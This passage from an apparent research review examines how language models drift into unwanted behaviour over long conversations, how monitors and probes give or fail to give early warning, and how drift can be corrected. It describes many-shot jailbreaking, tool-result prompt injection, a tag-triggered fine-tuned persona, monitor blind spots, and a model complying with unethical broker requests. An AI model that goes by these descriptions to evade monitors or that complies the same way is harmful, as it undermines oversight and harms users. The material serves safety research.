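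The central quantity is the hazard, the chance that a conversation fails at a given turn after surviving all the earlier ones. The chance of surviving several turns is the product of the chances of surviving each. With a constant hazard of 10%, for example, 43% of conversations survive eight turns. When the hazard is constant, each failure is sudden, but the share of conversations that have failed grows gradually.

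In 36,951 turns, an abrupt change in meaning from one user prompt to the next sharply raised the hazard, while a larger total of such changes since the start of the conversation lowered it. Li and colleagues call this total "cumulative drift" and suggest that models adapt as they survive more shifts.

Much of the apparent conflict between this and the studies in which change accumulates comes from different uses of the word "drift". Li and colleagues applied it to the user's prompts, while Lu and colleagues and Ding and colleagues measured changes in the model. A user can switch between subjects without shifting the model's behavior at all, or repeat one demand until the model complies.

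Selection could explain the protective effect without any adaptation. Suppose half the conversations are fragile, with a 50% chance of failing on each turn, and half are sturdy, with a 5% chance. The failure rate among conversations still going is 27.5% on the first turn but only 8% on the fifth, because few fragile conversations are left, even though no individual conversation has become safer. Similarly, a conversation that has already survived several large shifts is more likely to be a sturdy one. The total shift also keeps growing as a conversation continues, so any analysis that compares totals for whole conversations tends to link large totals with late failure.

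The studies also measure different outcomes. The survival analysis drops a conversation at its first wrong answer, so it can't distinguish a model that fails once and then recovers from one that never recovers. Studies that keep measuring after the first error can detect levelling off or a return to normal. The finding about abrupt prompts is more relevant to sudden change, since it links failures to the user's latest message.

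### Jumps in the input and jumps under steady input

A model's behavior can change abruptly because its input did, even if the model has no threshold. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message largely determines a model's position on the assistant axis, so a sudden change of subject should shift that position suddenly. This may explain both the day-21 switch in the delusion script and the failures after abrupt prompts. In the tipping formula and the two-state feedback example, however, the model can jump while the user does nothing new.

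The two causes can also combine. Suppose that 20 days of conversation have raised the log-odds of a behavior from −5 to −1, and that a message on day 21 adds another 3. The probability then jumps from 27% to 88%. The same message on the first day would have raised it only to 12%, so the size of the jump depends partly on the earlier conversation.

An experimenter could separate these effects by rearranging the script from Sterna and colleagues. If the questions about the AI began on day 5 and Claude Opus 4.1 switched that day, the main cause would be the content of the message. If it still switched on day 21 without ever getting those questions, the main cause would be accumulation. To detect a jump under steady input, the experimenter could keep the user's messages similar in content and tone and ask the same question in a copy of the conversation after every turn, as Ding and colleagues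 did at selected points. Each version would need many runs, because random sampling may make the model switch on different days under the same script.

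## Monitoring: how much warning each kind of change gives

A monitor's warning is useful only if it comes while there is still time to act. How early it comes depends on how gradually the behavior changes and on whether the monitor can read only the text or also output probabilities and activations.

### Lead time for three shapes

Suppose failure means that the probability of an unwanted behavior reaches 50%, and that this happens at shot 400. In a slow slide, the probability rises from zero by 0.125 percentage points per shot. In the earlier b = −20 example, the log-odds are −20 plus the square root of the number of shots, which gives an S-curve. In a jump, the probability stays at zero through shot 399 and is 100% from shot 400. The table shows the lead time for three alarm settings.

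| Alarm goes off when | Slow slide | S-curve, b = −20 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds reach −10 | 399 shots | 300 shots | 0 |
| Probability reaches 1% | 392 shots | 163 shots | 0 |
| Probability reaches 10% | 320 shots | 83 shots | 0 |

A monitor that sees only outputs has to estimate the probability of a bad output by counting bad ones. If each output is bad with probability p, the chance that n outputs include no bad ones is (1−p)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so a monitor needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad output.

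| Shots (b = −20) | Log-odds | Probability | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 2 in a billion | 1.5 billion |
| 100 | −10 | 1 in 22,000 | 66,000 |
| 200 | −5.9 | 1 in 350 | 1,050 |
| 237 | −4.6 | 1% | 300 |
| 317 | −2.2 | 10% | 29 |
| 400 | 0 | 50% | 5 |

A monitor that draws 300 samples per check therefore detects almost no sign of the behavior for most of the first 237 shots. Over those 237 shots, the log-odds rise steadily, covering 77% of the distance to zero.

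Few operators would draw 300 samples from one conversation. If a tester instead generates one reply after each shot and discards it, the first 237 shots produce 0.3 bad replies on average. The first bad reply appears by shot 263 in half of such runs and by shot 310 in 95% of them. Shot 310 is still 90 shots before the behavior reaches 50%. But if a single bad reply is a serious failure, such as usable instructions for a weapon, counting bad replies gives no advance warning.

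Some real jumps are less sudden than the one in the table. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extends the tipping formula to networks with many layers, where the output still flips when a continuous internal margin crosses zero. A person reading the text would see a sudden change, but a monitor with access to the margin might detect it shrinking first. The paper's tests on real models did not measure how early the margin would have revealed the change.

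When a new kind of user message causes a jump in behavior, the message may be the only warning. A monitor can use that warning by reading each message before the model replies. Li and colleagues, who linked wrong answers to abrupt changes between prompts, suggest that lightweight statistical models could estimate the risk at each turn.

### Who can read the early signals

A company that runs a model on its own machines can read the model's output probabilities and activations, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model. A business that uses another company's model usually receives only text, but sometimes also gets the probabilities of a few likely tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in 22,000 will rarely be among them. Someone using a chat window sees only the text.

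Even with full access, log-odds are easy to read only when the behavior can be expressed as a short answer. An operator can copy the conversation, add a yes-or-no question and read the probability of "yes". But the answer may not track what the model does. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, stated answers levelled off while the actions models chose kept shifting.

Text can also look normal after a model has lost track of its task. Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, compared the state of the task implied by an agent's behavior with the true state recorded by the test environment. Agents often kept taking valid actions after the two no longer matched. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) similarly reports that errors in the tracked state generally came before the first invalid action. A monitor can detect these errors early if it has access to the true state, but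 in real use it often won't.

Song and Cai also found that stress they added to a puzzle predicted collapse almost perfectly, but pressure that arose naturally during a task predicted later failure only modestly. A monitor that works on failures provoked by experimenters may therefore do much worse on ordinary ones.

### Alarms before repetitive loops

The most direct measurement of lead time concerns a simple failure, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches its length limit. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, marked the first token of each loop and checked whether monitors raised an alarm before it. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three models. They set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a validation set triggered an alarm.

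Researchers usually rate monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC ignores when the alarm goes off. For example, one rule flagged only the last token of any response that reached the 4,096-token limit. Its AUROC was above 0.998 for every model because looping responses always reach the limit, but the rule could never give advance warning.

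The table shows the results for probes that read each model's unmodified activations.

| Model | Looping responses | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Same, for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 116 | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 284 | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 315 | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

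Training small additional components in the layers below the probe raised the early rate to 72% for Apertus and 39% for Mistral. Mistral's median alarm still came 44 tokens after the loop began. Rules based on repetition in the text or on the model's confidence did little better than random alarms, and some did worse.

The choice of layer also affected how much warning the probe gave. In Apertus, AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer, but the share of tokens that the probe flagged in the 256 positions before a loop was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. Choosing a probe by AUROC could easily result in one that gives poor early warning.

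A lead of 172 tokens, or roughly 130 words, is enough for software to stop the response but not for a person to step in. The probe also flagged 5.6% of the healthy responses in the Apertus test set. The set had about 3,650 responses, so there were about 200 false alarms for 116 real loops.

These results are evidence that activations can contain a warning that the text lacks, but weaker evidence that the warning is dependable. The early rate fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral on prompts from sources that the probes had not been trained on. Loops in Apertus and Llama also tended to start after a healthy response would have ended, so the probes may have partly measured length. The exact lead depends on where the researchers placed the start of the loop, and they placed it before any repetition was visible. Loops may also build up differently from changes of persona.

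### Change-point alarms and the missing baseline

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested alarms on a slower failure. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each tracked a record such as a budget or inventory over 100 turns, answering one question per turn. With the full transcript in the context, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It fell even when the questions did not get harder. When a solver replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy over turns 21–100 averaged 65–71%.

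One of the alarms was CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", a standard method for detecting that an average has shifted. A simple version for detecting a fall is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + m − k − x_t)

where x_t is the score at turn t, m is the normal average and k is an allowance for small variations. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. Suppose normal accuracy is 0.8, k is 0.1 and h is 3. Each wrong answer adds 0.7 to the sum and each correct one subtracts 0.3. At normal accuracy the sum tends to fall by 0.1 per turn, so it usually stays near zero. If accuracy drops to 50%, the sum gains 0.2 per turn on average and reaches the threshold after about 15 turns. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

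CUSUM needs a stable period to define what is normal. Conversations with full transcripts had no such period, because the decline began at turn 1, even in those that Şenol had designed as stable references. In most configurations, no accuracy threshold could keep false alarms within the 5% target. Alarms on other measures caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

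Şenol also tested whether an alarm developed on one model works on another, using the conversations with correct summaries, which removed the early collapse and left only the scheduled changes. A CUSUM rule for accuracy developed on GPT-4o-mini caught 6 of 18 changes in Llama and 1 of 18 in Gemma. A rule based on the logical coherence of the answers signalled in 11 of the 18 conversations with changes for Llama and 16 of 18 for Gemma, but it also gave false alarms in 6 of the 12 conversations without changes for Llama and 3 of 12 for Gemma.

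Part of the problem was that these rules could not raise an alarm before turn 40. Şenol later tried a CUSUM that compared each turn with turns 1–30 and could raise one sooner.

| Model | Changes caught using accuracy | Changes caught using coherence | Coherence alarm came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 3 of 5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 1 of 7 |

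The last column counts only conversations in which both alarms went off. A deployed system doesn't have the correct answers needed to measure accuracy, so the coherence column, though weaker, is more realistic.

Other text measures were misleading. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% with full transcripts, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and its coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that has adopted a wrong total can keep reasoning from it, so its answers may look more consistent as they become less accurate.

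A single conversation also contains little data. In Şenol's simulations, accuracy started at 80% and had to fall by about 50 percentage points for an alarm on one conversation to catch the drop within 33 turns 80% of the time. Pooling 6 conversations reduced the necessary drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. But pooling works best when all the conversations change at the same turn. If each one jumps at a different turn, the pooled score falls gradually, and an alarm on it can't identify which conversations have already changed.

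The three models are far from the strongest available. A newer model, Gemma 4 31B, was left out because the individual questions were too easy for it, so the collapse might come later or not at all in current models. A monitor of any model would still have too little data in a single conversation.

### A text measure that moved while another stood still

Text monitors may do better if they track several aspects of a reply. In the 30-day delusion script, four models moved from factual explanation toward emotional support without recognizing the user's condition. Sterna and colleagues found that factual explanation declined steadily, with correlations of −0.73 to −0.89 between the factual explanation rating and the day. A monitor that checked only whether the models recognized the condition would have recorded no change.

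The decline in factual explanation is the stronger evidence, because the raters often disagreed about emotional support. It is also unclear whether the shift in advice predicts recognition, because these four models never reached it.

### False alarms accumulate

More frequent checks increase the chance of catching a change, but also the chance of a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the formula for n independent checks that each have a false-alarm rate p:

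chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1−p)^n

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over 10 checks and 64% over 20. A harmless 100-turn conversation checked at every turn would almost certainly trigger one. Keeping the total chance at 5% over 100 checks would require a rate of about 0.05% per check. Successive checks of one conversation share most of their context, so false alarms may accumulate more slowly than this, but it is hard to know in advance how much more slowly.

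Gao's experiments show that a monitor can miss many cases when false alarms are strictly limited. In one experiment, a probe predicted whether an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool result. Its AUROC was 0.92, but with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, had rates of 19% and 20% on new cases. Probes did better at recognizing high-stakes inputs and predicting refusals. Combined with text-based monitors, they caught 64% and 72% of those cases at the 5% setting.

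An operator can avoid guessing how false alarms accumulate by setting the threshold on whole conversations. The operator records the monitor's highest score in each of 59 harmless conversations, then sets the alarm to go off only for scores above all 59. This gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of similar harmless conversations will trigger it. The number 59 comes from the same calculation as the 3/p rule, with p = 5%. The guarantee holds only if later conversations resemble the 59 in length, subject and use.

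### Why a probe trained on short contexts can misread long ones

If a probe is trained only on short examples, the activation patterns it relies on may mean something different after fifty turns.

A probe's normal reading may change as a response gets longer. De Negri and colleagues found that their probes flagged more tokens in longer healthy responses, so a threshold set on short responses would cause too many false alarms on long ones.

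A probe's reading may also change in meaning, as it did when the factuality direction found by Lampinen and colleagues reversed. Choosing a different layer would probably not have helped, because the reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, where factuality first became readable, and persisted through the later layers. An operator who tested the probe only on general facts, where its readings stayed mostly stable, would wrongly conclude that it still worked.

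Adding long conversations to the training data should help if they cover the relevant topics and roles. But training this probe on one kind of reversal, the "opposite day" game, did not make it generalize to other conversations.

### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a nudge. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return and random nudges carry it farther. Researchers look for this effect in rising variance and rising autocorrelation, the similarity between successive measurements.

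For a standard type of tipping point, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, derive the approximate variance

variance = σ²/(4√|λ|)

where σ is the strength of the random disturbances and |λ| is the remaining distance to the tipping point. The variance doubles only after the system has covered three-quarters of that distance. Unrelated fluctuations can hide even this. If they make up 90% of the variance at the start, the doubling raises the measured total by only 10%. A lack of warning signs is therefore poor evidence that a system is far from tipping.

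A model that only accumulates evidence need not recover more slowly as a transition approaches. In the Bayesian account, nothing pulls the log-odds back after an unusually persuasive shot, so there is no recovery that could slow down. If old evidence fades at a constant rate, the shot's effect fades at that rate too, however close the transition is.

Feedback changes this. In the two-state example from the previous section, the share of a small nudge that remains after one turn is

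r + 2wp(1−p)

where r, w and p again stand for memory, the weight of the model's own reply and the probability of the new behavior. The second term grows as p approaches 50%, because a nudge then has a larger effect on the next reply. The table keeps r = 0.8 and w = 0.8, for which the jump comes at about u = 0.81.

| User's pressure (u) | Probability of new behavior | Nudge left after one turn | Turns for the nudge to halve | Variance, relative to first row |
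|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2% | 83% | 4 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 4% | 86% | 5 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 94% | 12 | 2.8 |

Most of the slowing comes just before the jump, when the probability has already risen fivefold. A monitor that could measure the probability would have had some warning even without detecting the slowing.

Rising variance in the outputs would be a misleading test because it can occur with or without feedback. For a yes-or-no behavior with probability p, the variance of a single output is p(1−p), which rises from about 0.01 when p is 1% to 0.25 when p is 50%. Recovery time is more informative. To measure it, an experimenter could copy a conversation at several points, add a small piece of evidence for the new behavior to each copy, and count how many turns its effect on the log-odds lasts.

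No one appears to have run this test on a language model approaching a behavioral switch. Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, looked for rising variance in human conversations instead, using a similar feedback model in which each person is more willing to repair a misunderstanding if the other is. Among 652 Wikipedia discussions, those that broke down showed more of the predicted signs in their wording, emotional meaning and attempts at repair. The differences were small, at 0.20 to 0.36 standard deviations, and a second collection gave mixed results. The measure of emotional meaning used later turns of each conversation, so it couldn't have given a warning while the conversation was happening.

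The nearest work on language models is *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), which tracked activations over multi-turn reasoning. Changes in the activations' direction and variance distinguished failing runs from successful ones before the runs ended. But the failing runs tended to settle too early, which looks more like falling variance than critical slowing down. Song and Cai found that agents' errors cluster in time, but slowing down would require the clustering to increase as collapse approaches. Ko and Geiping's debates between pairs of models would be a good place to test for slowing down, since those conversations seem to settle into stable regions.

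### How often to check

The interval between checks should be shorter than the expected lead time minus the time needed to respond. In the earlier b = −6 example, the behavior reaches 1% after 2 shots and 50% after 36. If checks were 50 shots apart, the rate would be 0.25% at the first check, at shot 0, and 74% at the second. With b = −20, the same interval would be adequate. A check of 300 samples would have a 57% chance of finding a bad output at shot 200 and a 99% chance at shot 250, so it would nearly always leave at least 150 shots before the behavior reaches 50%.

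Checks can be further apart when the shift is a slow slide, but each one should measure the change since the start of the conversation. In the slide described above, the probability rises only about 6 percentage points between checks 50 shots apart, so measuring only the change since the previous check might never trigger an alarm. Frequent checks can only limit the damage from a true jump. If the jump is equally likely at any turn, it goes unnoticed for half an interval on average.

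Intervals between checks should also depend on the amount of new context rather than on time or the number of messages. If a user pastes all 400 shots at once, only a check on the message, or on the reply before the user sees it, would come in time.

### Tests that stop too early

A test on short contexts is weak evidence of how a model will behave in long ones. With b = −20, the behavior has a probability of about 1 in 5,900 at 128 shots, so a tester who drew 1,000 samples would have an 84% chance of seeing no bad outputs, even though the probability would reach 50% at shot 400. In Şenol's experiment, a five-turn test would have measured 60% accuracy in models that soon fell to 10%.

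Short tests can also make different models look the same. If Sterna and colleagues had stopped after 20 messages, 10 of their 15 models would not have recognized the user's condition. Six of those 10 recognized it later, and four never did.

Testers should therefore cover the context lengths that people will use, and set probe thresholds using harmless conversations of those lengths. Where that is impractical, log-odds at several shorter lengths are more informative than counts of bad outputs. In the b = −20 example, the log-odds rise clearly over the first 128 shots, from −20 to −8.7, even though the 1,000 samples would probably contain no bad outputs.

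## Intervention: how the cost of correction changes with time

Detecting a behavioral shift is useful only if someone can still undo it. If examples in the context moved a model toward a new behavior, examples of the old behavior should move it back. But these counterexamples may have to outweigh all the evidence already in the context, in which case a late correction would need more of them than an early one.

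### Counting counterexamples

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the cost could grow. Suppose that

log-odds = −6 + (n1 − n2)/√(n1 + n2)

where n1 shots favor the new behavior and n2 counterexamples favor the old one. Without counterexamples, this is the earlier b = −6 curve, which reaches 50% at 36 shots.

| Shots for the new behavior | Probability before correction | Counterexamples to get below 50% | Counterexamples to get below 1% |
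|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 58% | 2 | 29 |
| 64 | 88% | 12 | 50 |
| 100 | 98.2% | 32 | 82 |
| 200 | 99.97% | 97 | 173 |
| 400 | over 99.99% | 248 | 362 |

After 40 shots, 2 counterexamples bring the probability of the behavior below 50%. After 100 shots, it takes 32. The number needed keeps growing even when the behavior has almost stopped changing. Between 100 and 200 shots, the probability rises by less than two percentage points, but the number of counterexamples needed triples. This growth is hard to see in the response rate but clear in the log-odds, which double from 4 to 8.

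Getting the behavior below 50% is also a lenient target. Getting it below 1% takes 29 counterexamples even after only 40 shots, and restoring the original 0.25% takes as many counterexamples as there were shots.

The formula assumes that a counterexample has the same weight as a shot, that order doesn't matter, and that returns diminish with the total number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to contexts in which every example supported the same persona, so extending it to mixed contexts is a guess. If returns diminished separately for each side (√n1 − √n2), correction after 100 shots would take 17 counterexamples instead of 32. With no diminishing returns and the same transition point, it would take 65.

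Forgetting has a larger effect. Suppose each shot adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the new behavior, each counterexample subtracts 0.5, and every new item shrinks the earlier evidence by 5%. Bringing the probability of the new behavior below 50% then takes 4 counterexamples after 40 shots, and 5 after either 100 or 1,000. Delay hardly matters because the evidence for the new behavior stops accumulating. The short memories that Gupta and colleagues found in coin-flip experiments suggest that some models might be this easy to correct. But the correction would fade just as quickly if the pressure toward the new behavior continued.

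### A different way back

In the illustration, 100 shots and 32 counterexamples give the same log-odds in any order. In a system with hysteresis, the order matters, and reducing the cause to the level at which the new behavior first appeared doesn't restore the old behavior. In the earlier two-state feedback example, the old behavior returned only after the user's pressure fell to less than half the level that caused the jump. With hysteresis, delay around the jump would therefore make correction especially difficult, since slightly reducing the pressure could prevent the jump but not reverse it.

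A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so an identical context always gives identical output probabilities. Any hysteresis must therefore come from something that persists between replies, such as the transcript or a memory file. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) illustrates this using agents with an explicit emotional state, measuring hysteresis as the area between the falling and recovering parts of the state's curve. The area was zero for an agent without a persistent state, 4.36 for one with simple persistence and 21.19 for one with strong inertia. Because the researchers built in the inertia, these figures demonstrate a way to measure hysteresis but don't estimate how much ordinary models have.

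A small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) comes closer to real use. The agent, based on GPT-4.1 mini, had a written self-description and a memory of past interactions. Tallam changed the description from careful to decisive, let the agent accumulate memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original description. A judge model's score for the agent's decisiveness had risen from 2.0 to 7.0 and fell only to 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift (3.4 of 5 points) remained.

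This is good evidence that correcting the most visible cause may not be enough, although it rests on five tasks. The memories still favored the new style, so the result doesn't show that a change can outlast all its causes. As Tallam points out, clearing the memories too would have given the model the same input as before the experiment. In a follow-up with two other models, the memory consisted of neutral technical questions and answers, and the responses were again far from the originals after the description was restored. Tallam acknowledges that almost any addition to the context might have had the same effect.

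### Recovery after a change of task

In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of delay directly. They trained small transformers to predict the outputs of linear and quadratic functions from examples. They then gave each transformer up to 20 examples of a linear function, followed by up to 20 of a quadratic one, and measured its error on the next quadratic prediction.

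More linear examples increased the error, and more quadratic examples reduced it, with diminishing returns. The pattern also held when the quadratic examples came first. After many linear examples, each quadratic example helped less, so the networks needed more of them to recover. With no linear examples, three or more quadratic ones usually brought the error almost to zero.

Recovery also depended on training. Networks trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones second recovered fastest when the context switched to quadratic, but did much worse when it switched to linear. Networks trained on both in random order recovered least, and after many linear examples, more quadratic ones barely helped them. A model may return more easily to the behavior its training favored most recently.

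These results support the idea that delay makes correction harder, but they don't show how much it would matter for a chatbot. The networks had no practice at recovering from a change of function because none of their training sequences contained one, whereas ordinary text changes subject often. In Sarfati and colleagues' experiment, a small Llama model that had seen 1,000 numbers from one distribution adapted fully to another within 300 numbers. Repeating Rød and colleagues' test on a chat model, with persona facts followed by ordinary assistant answers, would show whether chat models behave more like the networks or the Llama model.

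### Counter-evidence against a trained-in persona

Berczi and colleagues used counterexamples against a persona created by fine-tuning, which is a different problem from undoing a shift caused by context. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler's life, then filled its context with ordinary assistant answers, such as a reply that an AI has no physical form and so doesn't wear glasses.

| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Identified as Hitler before correction | Share of lost alignment recovered |
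|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 68% |
| 5 | 99% | 14% |

The researchers describe the later persona as having "crystallised". But the sigmoid that converts log-odds to probability could produce a similar difference on its own. If the counterexamples subtracted 2 from the log-odds in both cases, the identity rate would fall from 71% to 25% after two epochs, but only from 99% to 93% after five. If so, more counterexamples might still reverse the later persona, with little visible effect until the log-odds came close to zero.

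A few counterexamples sometimes strengthened the behavior. In models fine-tuned for one or two epochs, 4 or 8 counterexamples raised the rate at which the model identified as Hitler. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the counterexamples' question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data and triggered the persona before the content of the answers could counteract it.

The researchers also trained a model to adopt the persona only when a question had a particular tag. Counterexamples with the tag cut the identity rate from 60% to 0%, while counterexamples without it raised the rate to 72%. A correction may therefore need to match the conditions that bring out the behavior, which an operator may not know. The illustration is closer to the case of personas that come from context alone, for which Berczi and colleagues report that counterexamples slow the transition.

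### Reminders and their timing

Restating a model's instructions is simpler than writing counterexamples. When models played customers, Dongre and colleagues restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. This lowered average divergence from the reference model by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's alignment scores by 16% to 27%. In the rewriting task, reminders changed the estimated level at which drift settled, which fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. The averages are better evidence than these estimated levels, since random variation could explain much of the apparent settling.

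In some cases drift resumed after the reminder, as one would expect if a reminder adds evidence for the original behavior without removing the evidence against it. The researchers fixed both reminder turns in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether an earlier reminder would have worked better.

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, compared interventions at different times. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The researchers wanted the models to keep this persona, so a falling score indicated drift. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns.

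Some conversations included reminders on a fixed schedule. In others, a reminder appeared only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its value at turn 4. The reminder was either two general sentences or the full persona description. In a further condition, another model compared the student's current symptoms with the earlier ones and wrote an instruction to correct the difference.

| Content | Timing | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
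|---|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | Fixed schedule | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | Triggered by drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed schedule | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | Triggered by drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction | Triggered by drift | 18.9 | 87% |

Using monitoring only to time a fixed reminder had no clear advantage over sending it on a schedule. Leins and colleagues suggest that the trigger came too late, because it fired only after the persona had drifted a certain distance, whereas a schedule could act earlier. The trigger also typically produced more reminders, four or five per conversation compared with three on the schedule. A more sensitive trigger might do better, but it would produce even more reminders.

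Tailored instructions worked best but did not stop the decline. Their advantage may be partly an artefact, because the same 18 symptoms determined both the instructions and the score. The researchers tested them only with triggered timing, so giving them on a schedule might have worked equally well.

Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, the score changed little on average over intervals with a reminder and fell by about 5 points over those without one. The 5-point drop includes the steep decline at the start, so it exaggerates the difference. Still, the pattern suggests that reminders slow a shift while they continue and that the shift resumes when they stop. Reminders sacrifice little useful learning from context, since everything else in the conversation stays in place.

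### Limiting activations

Steering with constant strength delays a transition, as the persona experiments showed, but enough further evidence can overcome it. Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping, which corrects more strongly the further a model drifts. It sets a floor on the model's position along the Assistant Axis:

new h = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length one, h·v is the current position along the axis, and τ is the floor. If the floor is 10 and the position is 7, the formula adds 3 in the direction of the assistant. If the position is 12, nothing changes.

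The researchers set the floor at about the average position for ordinary assistant replies. They applied it at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. This reduced harmful responses to prompts that assigned a malicious persona by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence.

In principle, a floor could prevent a transition instead of delaying it, since extra context can't push the activations past the limit. But about 40% of the harmful responses remained, so either the floor was too low or some harmful behavior doesn't depend on this direction. It's unclear how much a floor would impair useful learning from context, because none of the four tests required a model to learn a new task from many examples. A floor might also interfere with harmless role-play. The method requires access to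 the model's activations, and Lu and colleagues tested it only on open models without reasoning.

In one of their conversations, the shift partly reversed without any intervention on the activations. Qwen, prompted to act as a broker of inside information, had answered a series of unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and the model's position gradually returned to the assistant's normal range. After that, it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated trials, though it had consistently answered the earlier ones. Its compliance in the other half suggests that the old context still had an effect even when the activations looked normal.

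### Training before deployment

Training that lowers the prior delays a transition without preventing it, and reduces the number of counterexamples needed to reverse it. In the illustration, if training cuts the prior odds tenfold, correction after 100 shots takes 13 counterexamples instead of 32. In the formula, lowering the prior doesn't impair unrelated learning from context, but real training can also change other behavior.

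A more ambitious approach is to make the shots less effective. Anil and colleagues found that training raised the intercept of the many-shot curve without flattening its slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) did flatten the slope, in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model on contexts in which many harmful or insulting replies were followed by an appropriate one, along with ordinary conversations and number puzzles. Some of these contexts used invented speaker labels instead of the standard ones. They think this variety explains why their result differs from the earlier one.

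With 48 examples of insults in the context, judge models rated only 3% to 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97% to 100% after training. The slope was close to zero or reversed on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, a set of harmful questions, it remained negative, and the researchers estimated that failures would begin at around 256 examples. For that dataset, training delayed the transition instead of removing it. The other three might also show a transition beyond 48 examples, the most that were tested.

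The trained model could still learn from context in the one task that tested this directly, which required working out from examples how to convert strings of ones and zeros into "evens" and "odds". It also refused fewer harmless requests than before training. However, its style was somewhat worse. In long, harmless conversations, judges found its replies appropriate but preferred the original model's by more than two to one.

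Removing the standard speaker labels from a user's text, so that an attacker has to invent replacements, nearly eliminated failures on three of the datasets without training. This keeps useful examples available, but it can't help when the misleading examples are the model's own earlier replies. Ackerman and Panickssery also tried steering, which either had too little effect or also disrupted normal learning from context.

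### Clearing, repairing and summarizing context

Only deleting the context is certain to reverse a shift caused by context alone. Deleting all of it returns the illustration to 0.25%, whether there were 40 shots or 400. Deleting later takes no more work, but it usually loses more useful information.

Saved copies of the context limit that loss. Suppose an operator saves one every 20 turns, and an alarm goes off 15 turns after a shift began. Returning to the last copy from before the shift discards between 15 and 35 turns, and each further turn of delay adds one more.

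*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) tested a similar idea in 30 programming scenarios with distracting material in the context. Continuing from a separate branch of the conversation improved the responses by only 2.5% but shortened the context by 58%. The paper also cites earlier research, which found that when models take a wrong turn in a conversation, they often "get lost and do not recover", even when the user supplies the correct information.

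A more selective approach removes only the error. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) considers an assistant that misreads "Not before 6 p.m." as a request for an early flight. Every flight it then suggests will be wrong, but the user's rejection doesn't reveal which earlier inference caused the problem. The method estimates the probability that the user wants each flight. The probability that an inference is wrong is the total probability of the flights it rules out. If an inference rules out two flights with probabilities of 50% and 30%, there is an 80% chance that it is wrong.

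The assistant deletes an inference that is very likely wrong, asks the user about one that is moderately suspicious and keeps the rest. This method cut the average number of extra turns needed to recover by 46% to 79% compared with the best alternative, and it preserves most of what the assistant has learned. It works best for errors that are separate, checkable statements, whereas a gradual change of persona may have no single inference to delete.

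Agents that run for hours usually summarize their context as it fills up. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, warns users that repeated summaries can make the model less accurate. A summary might undo a shift by dropping the examples that caused it, but summarizing made little difference in the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied.

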